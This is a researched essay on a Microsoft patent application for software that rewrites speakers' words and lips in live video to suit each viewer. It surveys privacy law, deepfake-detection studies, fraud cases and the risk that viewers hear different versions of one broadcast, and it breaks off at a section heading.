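Cleaner speech could help some listeners. Someone learning English may know "going to" but not "gonna", and a person with hearing loss may miss a mumbled word but understand a clearer version. El Khyat suggests that the technology could make communication more accessible.

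Microsoft already holds a patent on a related idea. Verdict's *Microsoft gets grant for automated communication session assistant for media customization settings* describes software that scans the sound, video and shared material in a call for particular events, then takes corrective actions based on settings related to a participant's physical characteristics. Edits made to meet a listener's needs are easier to justify than those made to suit their taste.

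The new application's list is flawed because it groups stutters and regional words with mumbling and mistakes as things to clean up. Joshua St. Pierre, a philosopher who stutters, criticised this way of thinking in *The Construction of the Disabled Speaker* (2012), arguing that stuttering becomes a disability partly because listeners expect speech to be smooth and to keep to a certain pace.

On that view, the listener's expectations should change, but the proposed system would alter the speaker's speech instead. It might even strengthen those expectations, because people who used the filter would hardly ever hear anyone stutter on a screen. Some people who stutter would not object, and might be glad to use such a filter on their own speech for an important talk. But if the software follows the viewer's profile, it could smooth out a stutter without anyone asking the speaker.

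A similar argument has already arisen over Sanas, a Californian company whose software changes call-centre workers' accents while they talk to customers. Marty Sarim, then the company's president, told the news site SFGATE in 2022 that accents are a problem only because they cause bias and misunderstanding. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who has studied call centres, objected that the software would help people avoid the fact that they are dealing with another human being.

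Sarim's defence has some force for a worker whom customers abuse because of an accent, but less for a lecturer or politician, whose audience chose to listen and may want to know where the speaker comes from. A filter for mispronunciations would also need a standard of correct speech, and dictionaries don't provide a simple one, since some list "nucular" because many people say it.

### A 2008 patent and a law on filtering films

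Microsoft's automatic censorship software, which The Register joked about in October 2008, had already been patented, as Simpson reported that month. Trend Hunter dates the application to 2004. According to the patent's abstract, the software compared incoming speech with a store of undesired words and altered the sound when the probability of a match passed a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software would catch more swearing but also alter more innocent words.

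Simpson explains that the software could then bleep the word, make it inaudible, or build a milder one from phonemes, the units of sound that make up speech, taken from what the speaker had said earlier. If a player had already said "dark" and "barn", for example, the software would have all the sounds it needed for "darn". The replacement would seem to be the speaker's own choice of word.

One intended use was online games, where several people talk at once and a human censor can't catch everything. Simpson also collected complaints from the technology forum Slashdot. One commenter thought anyone old enough to play the game was old enough to cope with the language. Another expected players to invent new swear words to fool the program. Invented words are a problem for any fixed list. An AI agent that judged words in context would be harder to fool, but its changes would also be harder for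 users to predict.

The idea of replacing words in a speaker's own voice had already appeared in the 2008 patent. That patent targeted profanity, obscenity and sexually explicit words, which broadcasters were already removing. The new application extends replacement to slang, coined terms and perhaps facts, where the case for changing anything is much weaker.

US copyright law treats removing material differently from replacing it. The Family Movie Act of 2005 allows members of a private household to mute or skip "limited portions" of a film they watch at home, without the copyright owner's permission. It also protects companies that supply the technology. The film must come from an authorised copy, and the technology may not create a fixed copy of the altered version.

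The Act's term for muting and skipping is "making imperceptible". Its definition excludes adding sound or pictures "over or in place of existing content". The Act therefore protects a household filter that silences "damn" but not one that changes it to "darn".

VidAngel, a Utah company, tested the limits of this protection. It bought films on disc, broke the copy protection and streamed the films to customers, who chose what to mute or skip. A customer typically paid $20 for a film and could sell it back for $19 after a day. Disney, Warner Bros. and other studios sued in 2016. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the service, ruling that the streams came from VidAngel's own unlawful copies rather than authorised ones. A jury awarded the studios $62.4 million in 2019, and the two sides settled for $9.9 million in 2020. VidAngel's filters only removed material, so the case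 didn't test the rule on replacing it.

The Act would not protect the word replacement at the centre of Microsoft's application. Replacement could still be legal, because a broadcaster that owned the rights to a programme could agree to it. The Act deals with the rights of film owners, not with whether viewers are misled or speakers object. But it shows that a law can let families avoid language they dislike without also protecting software that rewrites the dialogue. Automatic muting would be enough for much of what people want from a swearing filter.

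## The viewer's profile, the speaker's voice and the privacy concern

IBTimes UK raised a privacy concern, which applies to both viewers and speakers. The proposed system would store personal information about viewers, and it would analyse and imitate the voices and faces of speakers, who might never find out.

### What the profile could hold

Patentlyze and TechSpot both list the viewer's age, location and language, but TechSpot specifies "native language" while Patentlyze refers to the languages a viewer speaks. A native language is a better clue to where somebody comes from but is less useful for translation, since a native Polish speaker with good English doesn't need an English lecture translated.

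Mark gives the longest list of what a profile might contain, adding ethnicity, cultural background, religion, education level, and samples of speech and video. Neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot mentions these, so the only source for the most sensitive items is one blog post, although it links to the text of the filing. Mark writes that profiles "could contain" them, which suggests they are optional. The passage of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes requires a profile without listing its contents, so a system that stored only a viewer's age might satisfy it.

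Mark doesn't explain how each of these facts would help the software choose words. The examples below are invented.

| Item in the profile | What it could do to the words |
|---|---|
| Age | "Mortgage" becomes "home loan" for a child |
| Languages | A Spanish proverb becomes English for someone who speaks no Spanish |
| Location | A British speaker's "first floor" becomes "second floor" for an American |
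| Cultural background | "A Hail Mary" becomes "a last desperate try" for someone who has never watched American football |
| Education level | "Myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" |
| Religion | "Oh my God" becomes "Oh my goodness" |
| Ethnicity | "Eskimo" becomes "Inuit" for a viewer from the Arctic |

Religion and ethnicity are poor guides to what a particular person wants. Many believers say "Oh my God". Many Inuit dislike the word "Eskimo", but replacing it with "Inuit" would be wrong for the Yupik of Alaska, who are not Inuit. Asking viewers which words they want replaced would work better and require storing less information about them. The software could also store less about location, since it needs only the viewer's country, not their street, to handle "first floor".

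The speech and video samples are harder to explain, since the software doesn't need a picture of the viewer to choose words. Perhaps the inventors were thinking of people who both watch and speak, as in a meeting, and wanted the software to tidy their speech too. Or the software could estimate a viewer's age or accent from the samples instead of asking. That would be worse for privacy, because viewers could no longer decide what to disclose.

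### What a filter gives away

Harrison Dupré reads the filing as suggesting that viewers could watch any live event without hearing what they don't want to hear. To do that, the software needs data on what each viewer wants to avoid, which can be revealing even if every personal field in the profile is blank. A viewer who has the software replace "miscarriage" may recently have had one. Someone who blocks the names of beers and spirits may be trying to stop drinking. Someone who blocks "Oh my God" but no other profanity is probably religious.

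Preferences reveal more in combination, and they can suggest a viewer's religion even when no setting mentions it. Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of viewers belong to a small religious group, that half its members block a certain word, and that 1% of everyone else blocks it too. Among 10,000 viewers, 100 members and 98 others block the word, so knowing that someone blocks it raises the chance that they belong to the group from 2% to about half. If a second word follows the same pattern independently, about 50 members and one outsider block both, and the chance rises to 98%. Real preferences overlap more than this.

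Research on social media supports the general point. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), studied the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For a Christian and a Muslim, the figure was 82%. The predictions often relied on Likes with no obvious link to the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group.

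Likes record what people enjoy, and volunteers often had well over a hundred of them. A filter might have only five entries, but each could reveal more because the person cared enough to block it. Some guesses based on filters would be wrong, because parents set them for children and teachers set them for classes. A wrong guess about someone's religion or drinking can still do harm if an insurer or employer sees it.

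A log of edits would reveal more than the settings, because it would also record what the viewer watched and when. Americans have worried about such records since 1987, when a Washington newspaper published a list of the videos that Robert Bork, then a nominee to the Supreme Court, had rented. The following year, Congress passed a law against disclosing rental records.

### On the device or on a server

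For the viewer, a lot depends on whether the software runs on a phone or on a company's server.

If a phone does all the processing, the profile, the list of unwanted words and the log can stay on the phone. A company that never receives the data can't sell it, lose it to hackers or hand it to the police. But an app that edits video locally can still upload the profile as a backup or for advertising, even though the editing doesn't require it.

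Data that stays on a device can also be exposed there. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots for the user to search later and keeps all the data on the computer. Security researchers soon found that the early version stored its searchable text in an unencrypted database, which malicious software or another person with access to the computer could read. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the data and made the feature opt-in. A viewer profile on a family tablet would need the same safeguards, because viewers may most want to keep a secret from someone they live with.

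A server that edits the feed needs some information about each viewer, but not much. The phone could keep the profile and send only instructions, such as "English, no swearing", instead of "aged nine, lives in Leeds, Catholic". The platform would then have no record of the viewer's religion to leak, although it could still infer things about the viewer from the instructions.

Internet searches are a privacy risk in either arrangement. If the software looks up a plain equivalent for "myocardial infarction", the search company receives the phrase, the time and the viewer's internet address. Enough of these searches could show which broadcast the person was watching and which words they found difficult or offensive. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in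 Georgia, from her searches. Automatic searches about somebody else's words would reveal less than the searches people type themselves. A dictionary stored on the phone would avoid most of the automatic searches, but it couldn't support the instant fact-checking that Patentlyze mentions.

The accounts by Patentlyze, TechSpot and Mark mention no limits on how long the software would keep a profile, who could see it, or its use by advertisers. This omission isn't a sign of bad intent, because patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and properly explained, not whether it respects privacy, and applicants rarely discuss such matters. Likewise, a list of devices that could run the software doesn't commit Microsoft to keeping the data on them.

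### The people on screen

Keeping everything on the viewer's phone does nothing for the speaker, whose voice and face the phone would still imitate.

The software wouldn't need much of a speaker's voice to imitate it. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice it hadn't been trained on from a three-second recording, about the length of a sentence spoken on air. The researchers wrote that wider use should come with a way to make sure the speaker agrees. Later that year Microsoft announced a "personal voice" service for business customers, which required a recorded statement of consent from the person whose voice it would copy.

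None of the reports on the new filing mentions a similar step. A company could easily add one for its own presenters, whose contracts could cover it. It would be harder for a politician at a press conference, a caller to a phone-in or a child in a streamed school play. These people, or their parents, may have agreed to the appearance, but that does not mean they agreed to let software produce new speech in the speaker's voice. If each viewer switches the filter on at home, there may be no practical moment to ask.

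Analyzing a speaker's voice is a privacy problem even before the software changes a word. To erase a stutter, the software first has to detect it, which would in effect label the speaker as someone with a speech impediment. A log of its edits would preserve that label. In a workplace meeting, a manager could use the same log to see how often each employee mumbled or mispronounced a word. Nobody has reported that Microsoft plans this, and deleting the log and the voice model after each broadcast would largely prevent it.

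### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people in the EU. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Two items on Mark's list, ethnicity and religion, are special categories, and cultural background may reveal either. Age, languages, location and education are not, although a company still needs a lawful reason to store them.

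The obvious exception for Microsoft to use would be explicit consent. The company would have to ask viewers specifically whether it may store their religion, tell them why, and let them withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Consent must also be freely given, so Microsoft's claim to have it would be weak if the company refused to translate a lecture for people who left the religion field blank.

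Leaving out that field might not be enough. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. The court held that Article 9 applied because a partner's name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a list of blocked words could count as data about religion or health, though the case did not involve filters.

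Voice samples are a less clear case, because biometric data falls under Article 9 only when the purpose is to identify a particular person. Software that imitates a voice without using it to check who is speaking may therefore fall outside that part of the rule. A record that somebody stutters looks more like health data. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, a Swedish parish volunteer had written on her web page that a colleague had injured her foot, and the court treated this as information about health. Article 9 also makes an exception for data that people have made public themselves, and a platform might argue that this applies to people who stutter on live television.

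The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who ran the filter on a phone for private viewing would probably have no obligations to the speaker under it. Posting the edited clip online would be different, because the court held in Lindqvist, under an older law with the same exemption, that the exemption did not cover publication to everyone on the internet. The exemption also doesn't protect the supplier, so if Microsoft received the profile or processed the speaker's voice on its servers, it would have to comply in full. If it sold software that ran entirely on the phone and sent nothing back, it would have a good argument that it wasn't processing the data.

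### Illinois and Tennessee

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some states protect voices and faces. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is careless and $5,000 if it is deliberate or reckless.

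An ordinary recording of someone talking is not a voiceprint, but it is less certain whether a model built to imitate that person would be one. In 2022 a federal judge let a customer's lawsuit over McDonald's automated drive-through ordering proceed because the customer had plausibly alleged that the software extracted identifying features of the voice. If the law covers voice models, the operator of a server that edited a panel discussion in Chicago would need a signed release from each panellist and from any audience member whose question the server altered.

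Where the processing happens also matters. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data that unlocks its phones, because the data stayed on the users' own devices. Microsoft could make the same argument about a filter that ran on a viewer's phone. But the people suing Apple had chosen to scan their own faces and could delete the data, while a speaker could not choose whether a viewer's phone processed their voice or delete the data from it.

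Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers imitation by defining a person's voice to include a simulation of it. Anyone who makes a recognisable voice available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorised the use, can be sued. A platform that streamed edited speech to thousands of people would be at much greater risk than a viewer who edited it only for themselves. The Act also covers software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, though Microsoft could argue that its software is mainly for translation or clearer speech. News and sports broadcasts are exempt to the extent that the constitutional right to free speech protects them. That exemption makes sense for a station that shows what a senator said, but it is doubtful that it would protect a station that changed the senator's words.

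## Redrawn lips and whether live video can be trusted

TechSpot suggested that people could watch an altered stream without realising it, because the proposed system would adjust the speaker's lips around each edit. The site added that scammers already swap faces in live video, and that changing the words as well could take fraud and misinformation "to new levels". InternetUA expected the smoothing on either side of an edit to make changes practically unnoticeable. El Khyat was more concerned about video's standing as evidence.

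Researchers have tested how well people and software can detect edits much like those Microsoft describes. The effect of such edits on trust in video is harder to measure, though a few experiments are relevant.

### Why live video gets extra trust

People trust live video mainly because there used to be so little time to alter it. A forger with a recording can try an edit many times and publish the best attempt, but a live picture reached viewers within seconds. Not even a film studio could have replaced a sentence and redrawn the speaker's mouth that fast, and the broadcasters' short delay left time only for a bleep or a cut.

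Live events also have witnesses and unplanned moments, such as a heckler or a sudden downpour. Software like Microsoft's would remove only the protection that came from having too little time to edit. Reporters at a press conference would still have heard the original word, although few people at home would check with them. A heckler might even make an edited broadcast more convincing, because the interruption and most of the reply would be real.

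### What a one-word edit leaves alone

A one-word edit gives a suspicious viewer much less to examine than a fully generated performance, where they can check the blinking, the teeth, the hair and a minute or more of the voice. *EfficientSync* (2026) describes lip-sync software as replacing the mouth region while keeping the background and the pose of the upper face. In the invented bridge example, the system altered 35 frames. An hour-long speech at 50 frames a second has 180,000 frames, so an edit of that size would affect about one in 5,000, and even in those frames the eyes, hands and room would be genuine.

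The voice is also easier to get right, since the software can copy it from speech recorded moments earlier in the same room. But listeners hear real speech just before and after the altered words, so a small jump in pitch or echo may stand out more than it would in a fully synthetic clip.

Studies of other partial fakes suggest that small changes are harder to spot. In a survey for *RLDF* (2026), 37 people rated altered still images from 0 (completely real) to 5 (completely fake). The two full-face swaps averaged 2.92 and 2.38, while one altered nose averaged 1.11. The test was very small, with two images of each kind. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people sorted video clips with 75.3% accuracy and had more trouble catching subtle repairs to part of the picture than obvious changes of style.

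### How often viewers notice

The research dataset closest to Microsoft's idea is AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of more than 1.1 million clips. In *AV-Deepfake1M*, Cai, Hayat and colleagues (2023) describe making about 860,000 of them by altering real videos. They transcribed each video and had ChatGPT reverse its meaning by replacing, inserting or deleting words, making about one edit for every ten seconds. They then cloned the speaker's voice to say any new words, matched the loudness, restored the background noise and generated new lip movements. In some clips they changed only the sound or only the picture. Microsoft's design adds the viewer profile and a time limit of a few seconds.

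In 2023 the team showed some of these clips to 25 people with experience of video manipulation. Half the clips were genuine, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The participants scored 68.6%, compared with 84.0% on LAV-DF, an older and cruder dataset, and they rarely located the edit.

In a more recent study, *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) paid 120 online workers to judge 48 clips from AV-Deepfake1M, most of them under ten seconds long. Each clip received ten judgments.

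| What the makers had changed | Judgments that called the clip authentic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% |
| Sound only | 45.0% |
| Picture only | 58.3% |
| Sound and picture | 60.8% |

Changing the lips as well as the sound raised the share of missed edits from 45% to almost 61%. Majority voting didn't help much, since most workers judged 26 of the 36 altered clips authentic. The study used only 12 clips of each kind, and the fakes were made with 2023 tools. The workers also knew they were looking for manipulation, while people watching a speech at home usually aren't looking for it.

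*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger difference. The researchers replaced all the speech in short clips and asked ten people which videos were real. The viewers identified 87% to 88% of the fakes when the lips still followed the original words, but only 35% to 37% when software had redrawn the mouth to match the new speech. Ten people is a tiny sample, but a gap of about fifty points is hard to dismiss, especially since the software, Wav2Lip, dates from 2020.

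The two studies found different detection rates for fakes with altered sound and untouched lips. Zong's viewers caught nearly nine in ten, while Soprano's workers caught a little over half. The length of the edit probably explains much of the difference, because a mismatch between lips and sound is easier to notice when it lasts three seconds than when it lasts a third of a second.

People do better on some other deepfakes. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hearing participants correctly judged 88.0% of clips in a test that included synthetic voices, lip-sync and face swaps. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored 76.4%, mainly because they more often mistook genuine clips for fakes. Microsoft's design could be a particular problem for deaf viewers who lip-read, since the software would redraw the speaker's lips, the part of the picture they rely on most.

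TechSpot and InternetUA were right, then, that matching lips would help to hide an edit.

### What detection software can find

Detection software does better than people, at least on the kinds of fakes it was trained on. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) expanded the earlier dataset to two million clips, with newer generators and the kinds of damage common in online video, such as compression and dropped frames. In a competition the team ran, the winning detector would score a random altered clip as more suspicious than a random genuine one about 98% of the time.

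Locating the edit was harder. The best team's average precision, a score that rises with edits found and falls with false alarms, was 77.9% when its guess had to overlap the edited stretch by at least half. The score dropped to 34.3% when the match had to be nearly exact.

Part of the difficulty, according to Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026) in *LoCC*, is that many detectors check whether the sound and lips agree, and a very short edit gives them too little to compare. Their software predicts each frame of the mouth from the frames before and after it, and treats a poor match as a sign of possible editing. This raised average precision on AV-Deepfake1M from 23% to 41% under the looser overlap standard.

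*Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that splits each video into single words and judges each one separately. This suits Microsoft's design, which also picks out words to replace. The detector scored 97.3% on AV-Deepfake1M, but the test clips featured people who also appeared in the training clips. The same detector scored only 45.2% on LAV-DF, whose fakes people find easier to spot, so it had probably learned the traces of particular tools rather than general signs of editing.

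Other detectors also struggle with unfamiliar fakes. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested clips in which the voice track, the video track or both were entirely fake. The table compares its best trained detector with two others. The three teams used different measures, so only the drop within each row is meaningful.

| Detector | Kind of fake | Familiar fakes | Unfamiliar fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
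| Wang and colleagues | Single words | 97.3% | 45.2% |
| Zong and colleagues | Whole short clips with redrawn lips | 94.2% | 82.8% |
| Raza and colleagues | Whole clips with a fake voice, picture or both | 98.4% | 78.3% |

Microsoft could train a detector on the output of its own software to recognize the fakes it makes, but a newspaper checking a clip from an unknown source wouldn't have that advantage.

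General-purpose AI models are a poor substitute. Raza and colleagues tested twelve, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified which track was fake, if any, in 35.6% of clips, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognised only 7.5% of clips in which the voice alone was fake. Google has since released Gemini 4, which they did not test.

*AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, 2026) tested longer videos, typically about a minute and a half, in which edits took up around 9% of the running time. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba did little better than chance when asked directly. But a separate detector that the researchers trained on the internal signals of one of those models scored 96 out of 100, where 50 means guessing. Those signals evidently contained signs of editing that were missing from the model's answers. The edits often lasted several seconds, so detection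 may be less accurate when only a single word is changed.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms over a long speech. Suppose a speaker says 9,000 words in an hour and software changes five of them. A detector that caught all five but wrongly flagged one genuine word in 500 would flag 23 words, 18 of them genuine. Somebody would have to check all 23, ideally against the original recording.

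### What software can already do live

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to redrawing lips in a live broadcast. *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes the mouth in existing video at 31 frames a second on a single high-end graphics processor. The paper gives the wait for the first frame as 0.32 milliseconds, probably an error for 0.32 seconds, since producing one frame takes about 32 milliseconds. *ComplexSync* (Cai, Ma and Huang, 2026) reports more than 70 frames a second for software designed for difficult scenes.

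In the bridge example, the system needed 25 new frames of the official's mouth. Generating them at 70 frames a second would take 0.36 seconds, and the edit would be ready just in time. At 31 frames a second, it would take 0.8 seconds, and the edit would be about 0.4 seconds late. Increasing the delay from four seconds to five would fix this.

Faster processing still reduces quality somewhat. On a standard measure of how well lips match sound, the faster version of Lip Forcing scored 6.9, a larger version scored 7.6, and real video scored 8.0. The larger version ran at only 15 frames a second. The images were 512 pixels square, which may be enough for a speaker at a distant lectern but not for a close-up on a large television.

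Voice cloning is also fast enough. In 2025 the security company NCC Group demonstrated it on live phone calls with a delay of about half a second. The remaining challenge is to combine these parts with speech recognition and sensible word choice, and to make the combined system work reliably for hours.

Companies already sell or offer much of this for translation, but mostly without changing the lips.

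| Product | Live speech or recorded video | What the listener hears | Redrawn lips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube auto dubbing | Recorded | A translated voice track | Not as standard, though YouTube has tested it |
| Meta's translations for Reels | Recorded | A translation in an imitation of the creator's voice | Yes, if the creator chooses |
| Microsoft Teams Interpreter | Live | A translation, optionally in an imitation of the speaker's voice | No |
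| Google Meet speech translation | Live | A translation in a voice like the speaker's | No |
| Microsoft Edge video translation | Recorded, translated during playback | A translated synthetic voice | No |

Rijo (2026) describes the dub in *Explaining auto dubbing* as an alternative soundtrack attached to the original upload, and reports that AI dubbing reaches six million viewers a day. Even this simpler kind of editing can go unnoticed. Corbett (2026) tells readers in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* that they may have heard these voices without realising it, and that they can avoid some of the dubs by setting their preferred languages.

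Microsoft has worked on this kind of translation since at least 2012, when Rick Rashid, then its head of research, gave a talk in Tianjin, China, while software translated his English into Mandarin and spoke it in an imitation of his voice. The company has also altered faces in live video. Its Eye Contact feature, introduced on a Surface computer in 2020, redraws a caller's eyes so that they seem to look into the camera. Few people would call this deceptive, partly because callers turn it on themselves and it doesn't change what they say.

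### Fraud, and what Microsoft's idea would add

The best-known deepfake fraud in a video meeting probably used prerecorded rather than live video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a meeting that seemed to include the chief financial officer. Police later said the fraudsters had recorded the footage in advance and nobody on screen had interacted with the employee.

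Two cases from 2024 are better examples of live swaps. In October, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million from men across Asia. When victims asked for a video call, members of the group used face-swapping software to appear as the women they were pretending to be. In September, someone posing as the Ukrainian politician Dmytro Kuleba held a video call with the US senator Ben Cardin. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, but Cardin grew suspicious of the questions and ended the call.

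Cardin could judge how the caller behaved in conversation, but someone watching a speech can't ask the speaker anything, and the speaker's behaviour in an edited broadcast would be genuine anyway. TechSpot's comparison with scammers covers only part of the risk. A scammer has to pass as someone else, while the proposed system would alter the speech of the real person on a channel the viewer already trusts.

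An attacker would need control of the feed, the viewer's device or the rules that choose the words to misuse the system. A romance scammer has little use for it because ordinary face-swapping software is available. It would be more useful to a dishonest broadcaster or a hacker inside a streaming platform. For example, changing "don't send money" to "do send money" in a bank's genuine live announcement could fool customers who would have ignored a message from a stranger.

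Publishing the application gives criminals little help, since anyone can already download lip-sync tools such as Wav2Lip. If Microsoft built the software into a widely used product, the main difference would be that many people who could never assemble the separate tools could alter live speech through a settings menu.

Microsoft has been cautious about related technology. In April 2024 its researchers described VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a voice recording into a video of a talking face. On a desktop computer, the system could produce up to 40 frames a second after a starting delay of 170 milliseconds. Microsoft said it had no plans to release a demonstration or product until it was certain people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulations.

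Microsoft filed the application for altering live speech about a year later, but this does not necessarily mean that its policy had changed. The software also works differently, since VASA-1 animates a still picture and the proposed system would edit real video. But the researchers' concern about impersonation applies to both, and if Microsoft ever launched the newer system, it would be reasonable to expect the company to explain publicly what had changed.

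### Dismissing real footage as fake

El Khyat's worry about evidence also applies to unaltered video. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give to dishonest people, who can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This excuse becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes.

*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) recounts how soldiers in Gabon who thought a video of President Ali Bongo was fake attempted a coup in January 2019. He had appeared in it after months out of public view, and he later confirmed that it was real. Bongo had had a stroke, and the soldiers also doubted his fitness to govern.

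Dismissing a recording as a deepfake doesn't always work. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the response to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who claimed in 2023 that a recording of himself and another politician was an AI deepfake. Many people distrusted his statement, and one replied that he wasn't important enough for anybody to fake his voice.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was false. The denials won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but had little effect on those who had seen it on video. This suggests that people still had much of the trust in video that El Khyat fears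 they will lose. But the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing deepfakes were much rarer.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, without making them better at recognising fakes. News stories about Microsoft's application could have a small, similar effect.

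If software like this became common, a politician could more easily deny having said a particular word. He or she could admit to the rest of the speech and blame the viewer's filter for that word. This would be more plausible than denying a whole speech that hundreds of people remember attending, because witnesses are less reliable about exact words and the filter might really have changed one. At present the excuse would be easy to reject, because nobody is known to be watching speeches through Microsoft's system.

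## Different words for different viewers of one broadcast

Claim 1 ties each edit to a viewer profile, so two people watching the same speech could hear different words, as IBTimes UK warned. The financial blog ZeroHedge credits the same worry to Dexerto, a gaming and entertainment site. Harrison Dupré raised the related concern that filtering on a "highly-personalized level" would subtly alter reality as it happens. Both bdnews24 and Sina retold this as a fear of personalised information bubbles. Sina added that edited streams could still cause confusion once people passed them on, even if someone had kept the original.

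Hearing different words from other viewers and living in a bubble are separate problems. Software that softened every insult in the same way for everyone would shield viewers from insults, but they would all still hear the same speech. If the software explained slang differently in Texas and in Leeds, viewers would hear different versions with nothing hidden from them.

### One sentence, three viewers

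In a hypothetical debate, a candidate for mayor says of her rival, "He lied to y'all about the clinic, and 400 people got screwed." Three neighbours watch, each on their own phone.

| Viewer | Profile and settings | What the viewer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | No changes | "He lied to y'all about the clinic, and 400 people got screwed" |
| Ben | Softens offensive words | "He misinformed y'all about the clinic, and 400 people lost out" |
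| Chloe | English as a second language, facts checked against a search | "He lied to all of you about the clinic, and 340 people got treated badly" |

The next day, Ana says the candidate should apologise for calling her rival a liar. Ben replies that she never did. He heard "misinformed" in the candidate's own voice and saw her mouth form the word. Chloe agrees with Ana about "lied" but tells her that the number was 340. All three remember correctly, whereas usually when people disagree about the exact words of a debate, at least one of them has misremembered.

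The edit also affects how Ben sees the other candidate. Suppose that candidate answers, "Don't you call me a liar." Ana hears him defend himself against an accusation, but Ben never heard the accusation, so the candidate seems to him to bring up lying unprompted, which makes him look touchy or even guilty.

A newspaper that quoted the word "lied" could settle the argument, but only if Ben knew about the filter. Otherwise he could reasonably think the paper had misquoted her, and he could post a clip from his phone as evidence. A saved original would help if he had access to it and thought to check it.

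If the three had watched on one television, they would have heard the same version, no matter whose profile the software used. With AR glasses, two people sitting together could hear different versions of the same debate.

### Knowing what everyone else heard

A live broadcast tells viewers what somebody said and gives them a good idea of what everyone else has heard. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that this second kind of information explains much of the power of ceremonies, rallies and popular television. He called it common knowledge, a term from philosophy. In an article about the book, *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), he explains that a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In practice, people see something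 happen in front of a crowd and assume that everybody there knows about it, without working through the whole chain.

Common knowledge matters most when people will do something only if enough others do it too. Chwe imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others came. Telling each of them privately wouldn't be enough, because none would know whether the others had heard. A public announcement solves the problem. *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, an article on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, applies the idea to a presidential inauguration. What happens in the ceremony matters less than all the viewers knowing that the others are watching it too, so nobody doubts that everyone else knows who the president is.

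Chwe also used the idea to explain the price of advertising. According to a summary in a blog post by Nyhan (2005), companies pay extra to advertise on popular shows when they sell "social goods", such as beer, trainers and cars, which people like partly because others do. Apple introduced the Macintosh with an advert during the 1984 Super Bowl. People had more reason to buy a new kind of computer if they expected others to, since a popular machine attracts more software.

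Gies College of Business (2026) reports that brands still spend millions on a 30-second Super Bowl advert, partly because so many people watch the game together. This only weakly supports Chwe, because the high price may have other causes. Super Bowl viewers watch the adverts unusually closely, and they include people whom advertisers struggle to reach on any other night.

An experiment in the Mexican state of Oaxaca gives more direct evidence. Eric Arias, then a graduate student at New York University, played an audio soap opera against domestic violence to people in a rural community. According to Chwe, it affected the attitudes of people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but had no significant effect on those who heard it at home on a CD player. Everyone heard the same programme, but the public listeners knew that their neighbours had heard it too. However,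 the experiment covered only one community, and people at a meeting could also discuss what they had heard.

In *Media Events* (1992), Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz used the term for great occasions that television stations broadcast live, interrupting their normal schedules, such as the first Moon landing, the Pope's 1979 visit to Poland and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana Spencer. They also included contests such as presidential debates. People feel they ought to watch these events and often gather to do so, and part of the experience is knowing that the rest of the country is watching. Dayan and Katz thought such broadcasts could bind a society together for a while, but could also serve whoever staged them.

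In High Times' *Collective mind researchers examine social effects of watching the same thing together*, the researcher Garriy Shteynberg says that sad films seem sadder to people who watch them together. For this effect, viewers need only believe that others are watching at the same time, even across the country. Secret edits would leave that belief intact, so viewers could still feel that they had shared a speech when they had heard different versions of it.

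### The step that breaks

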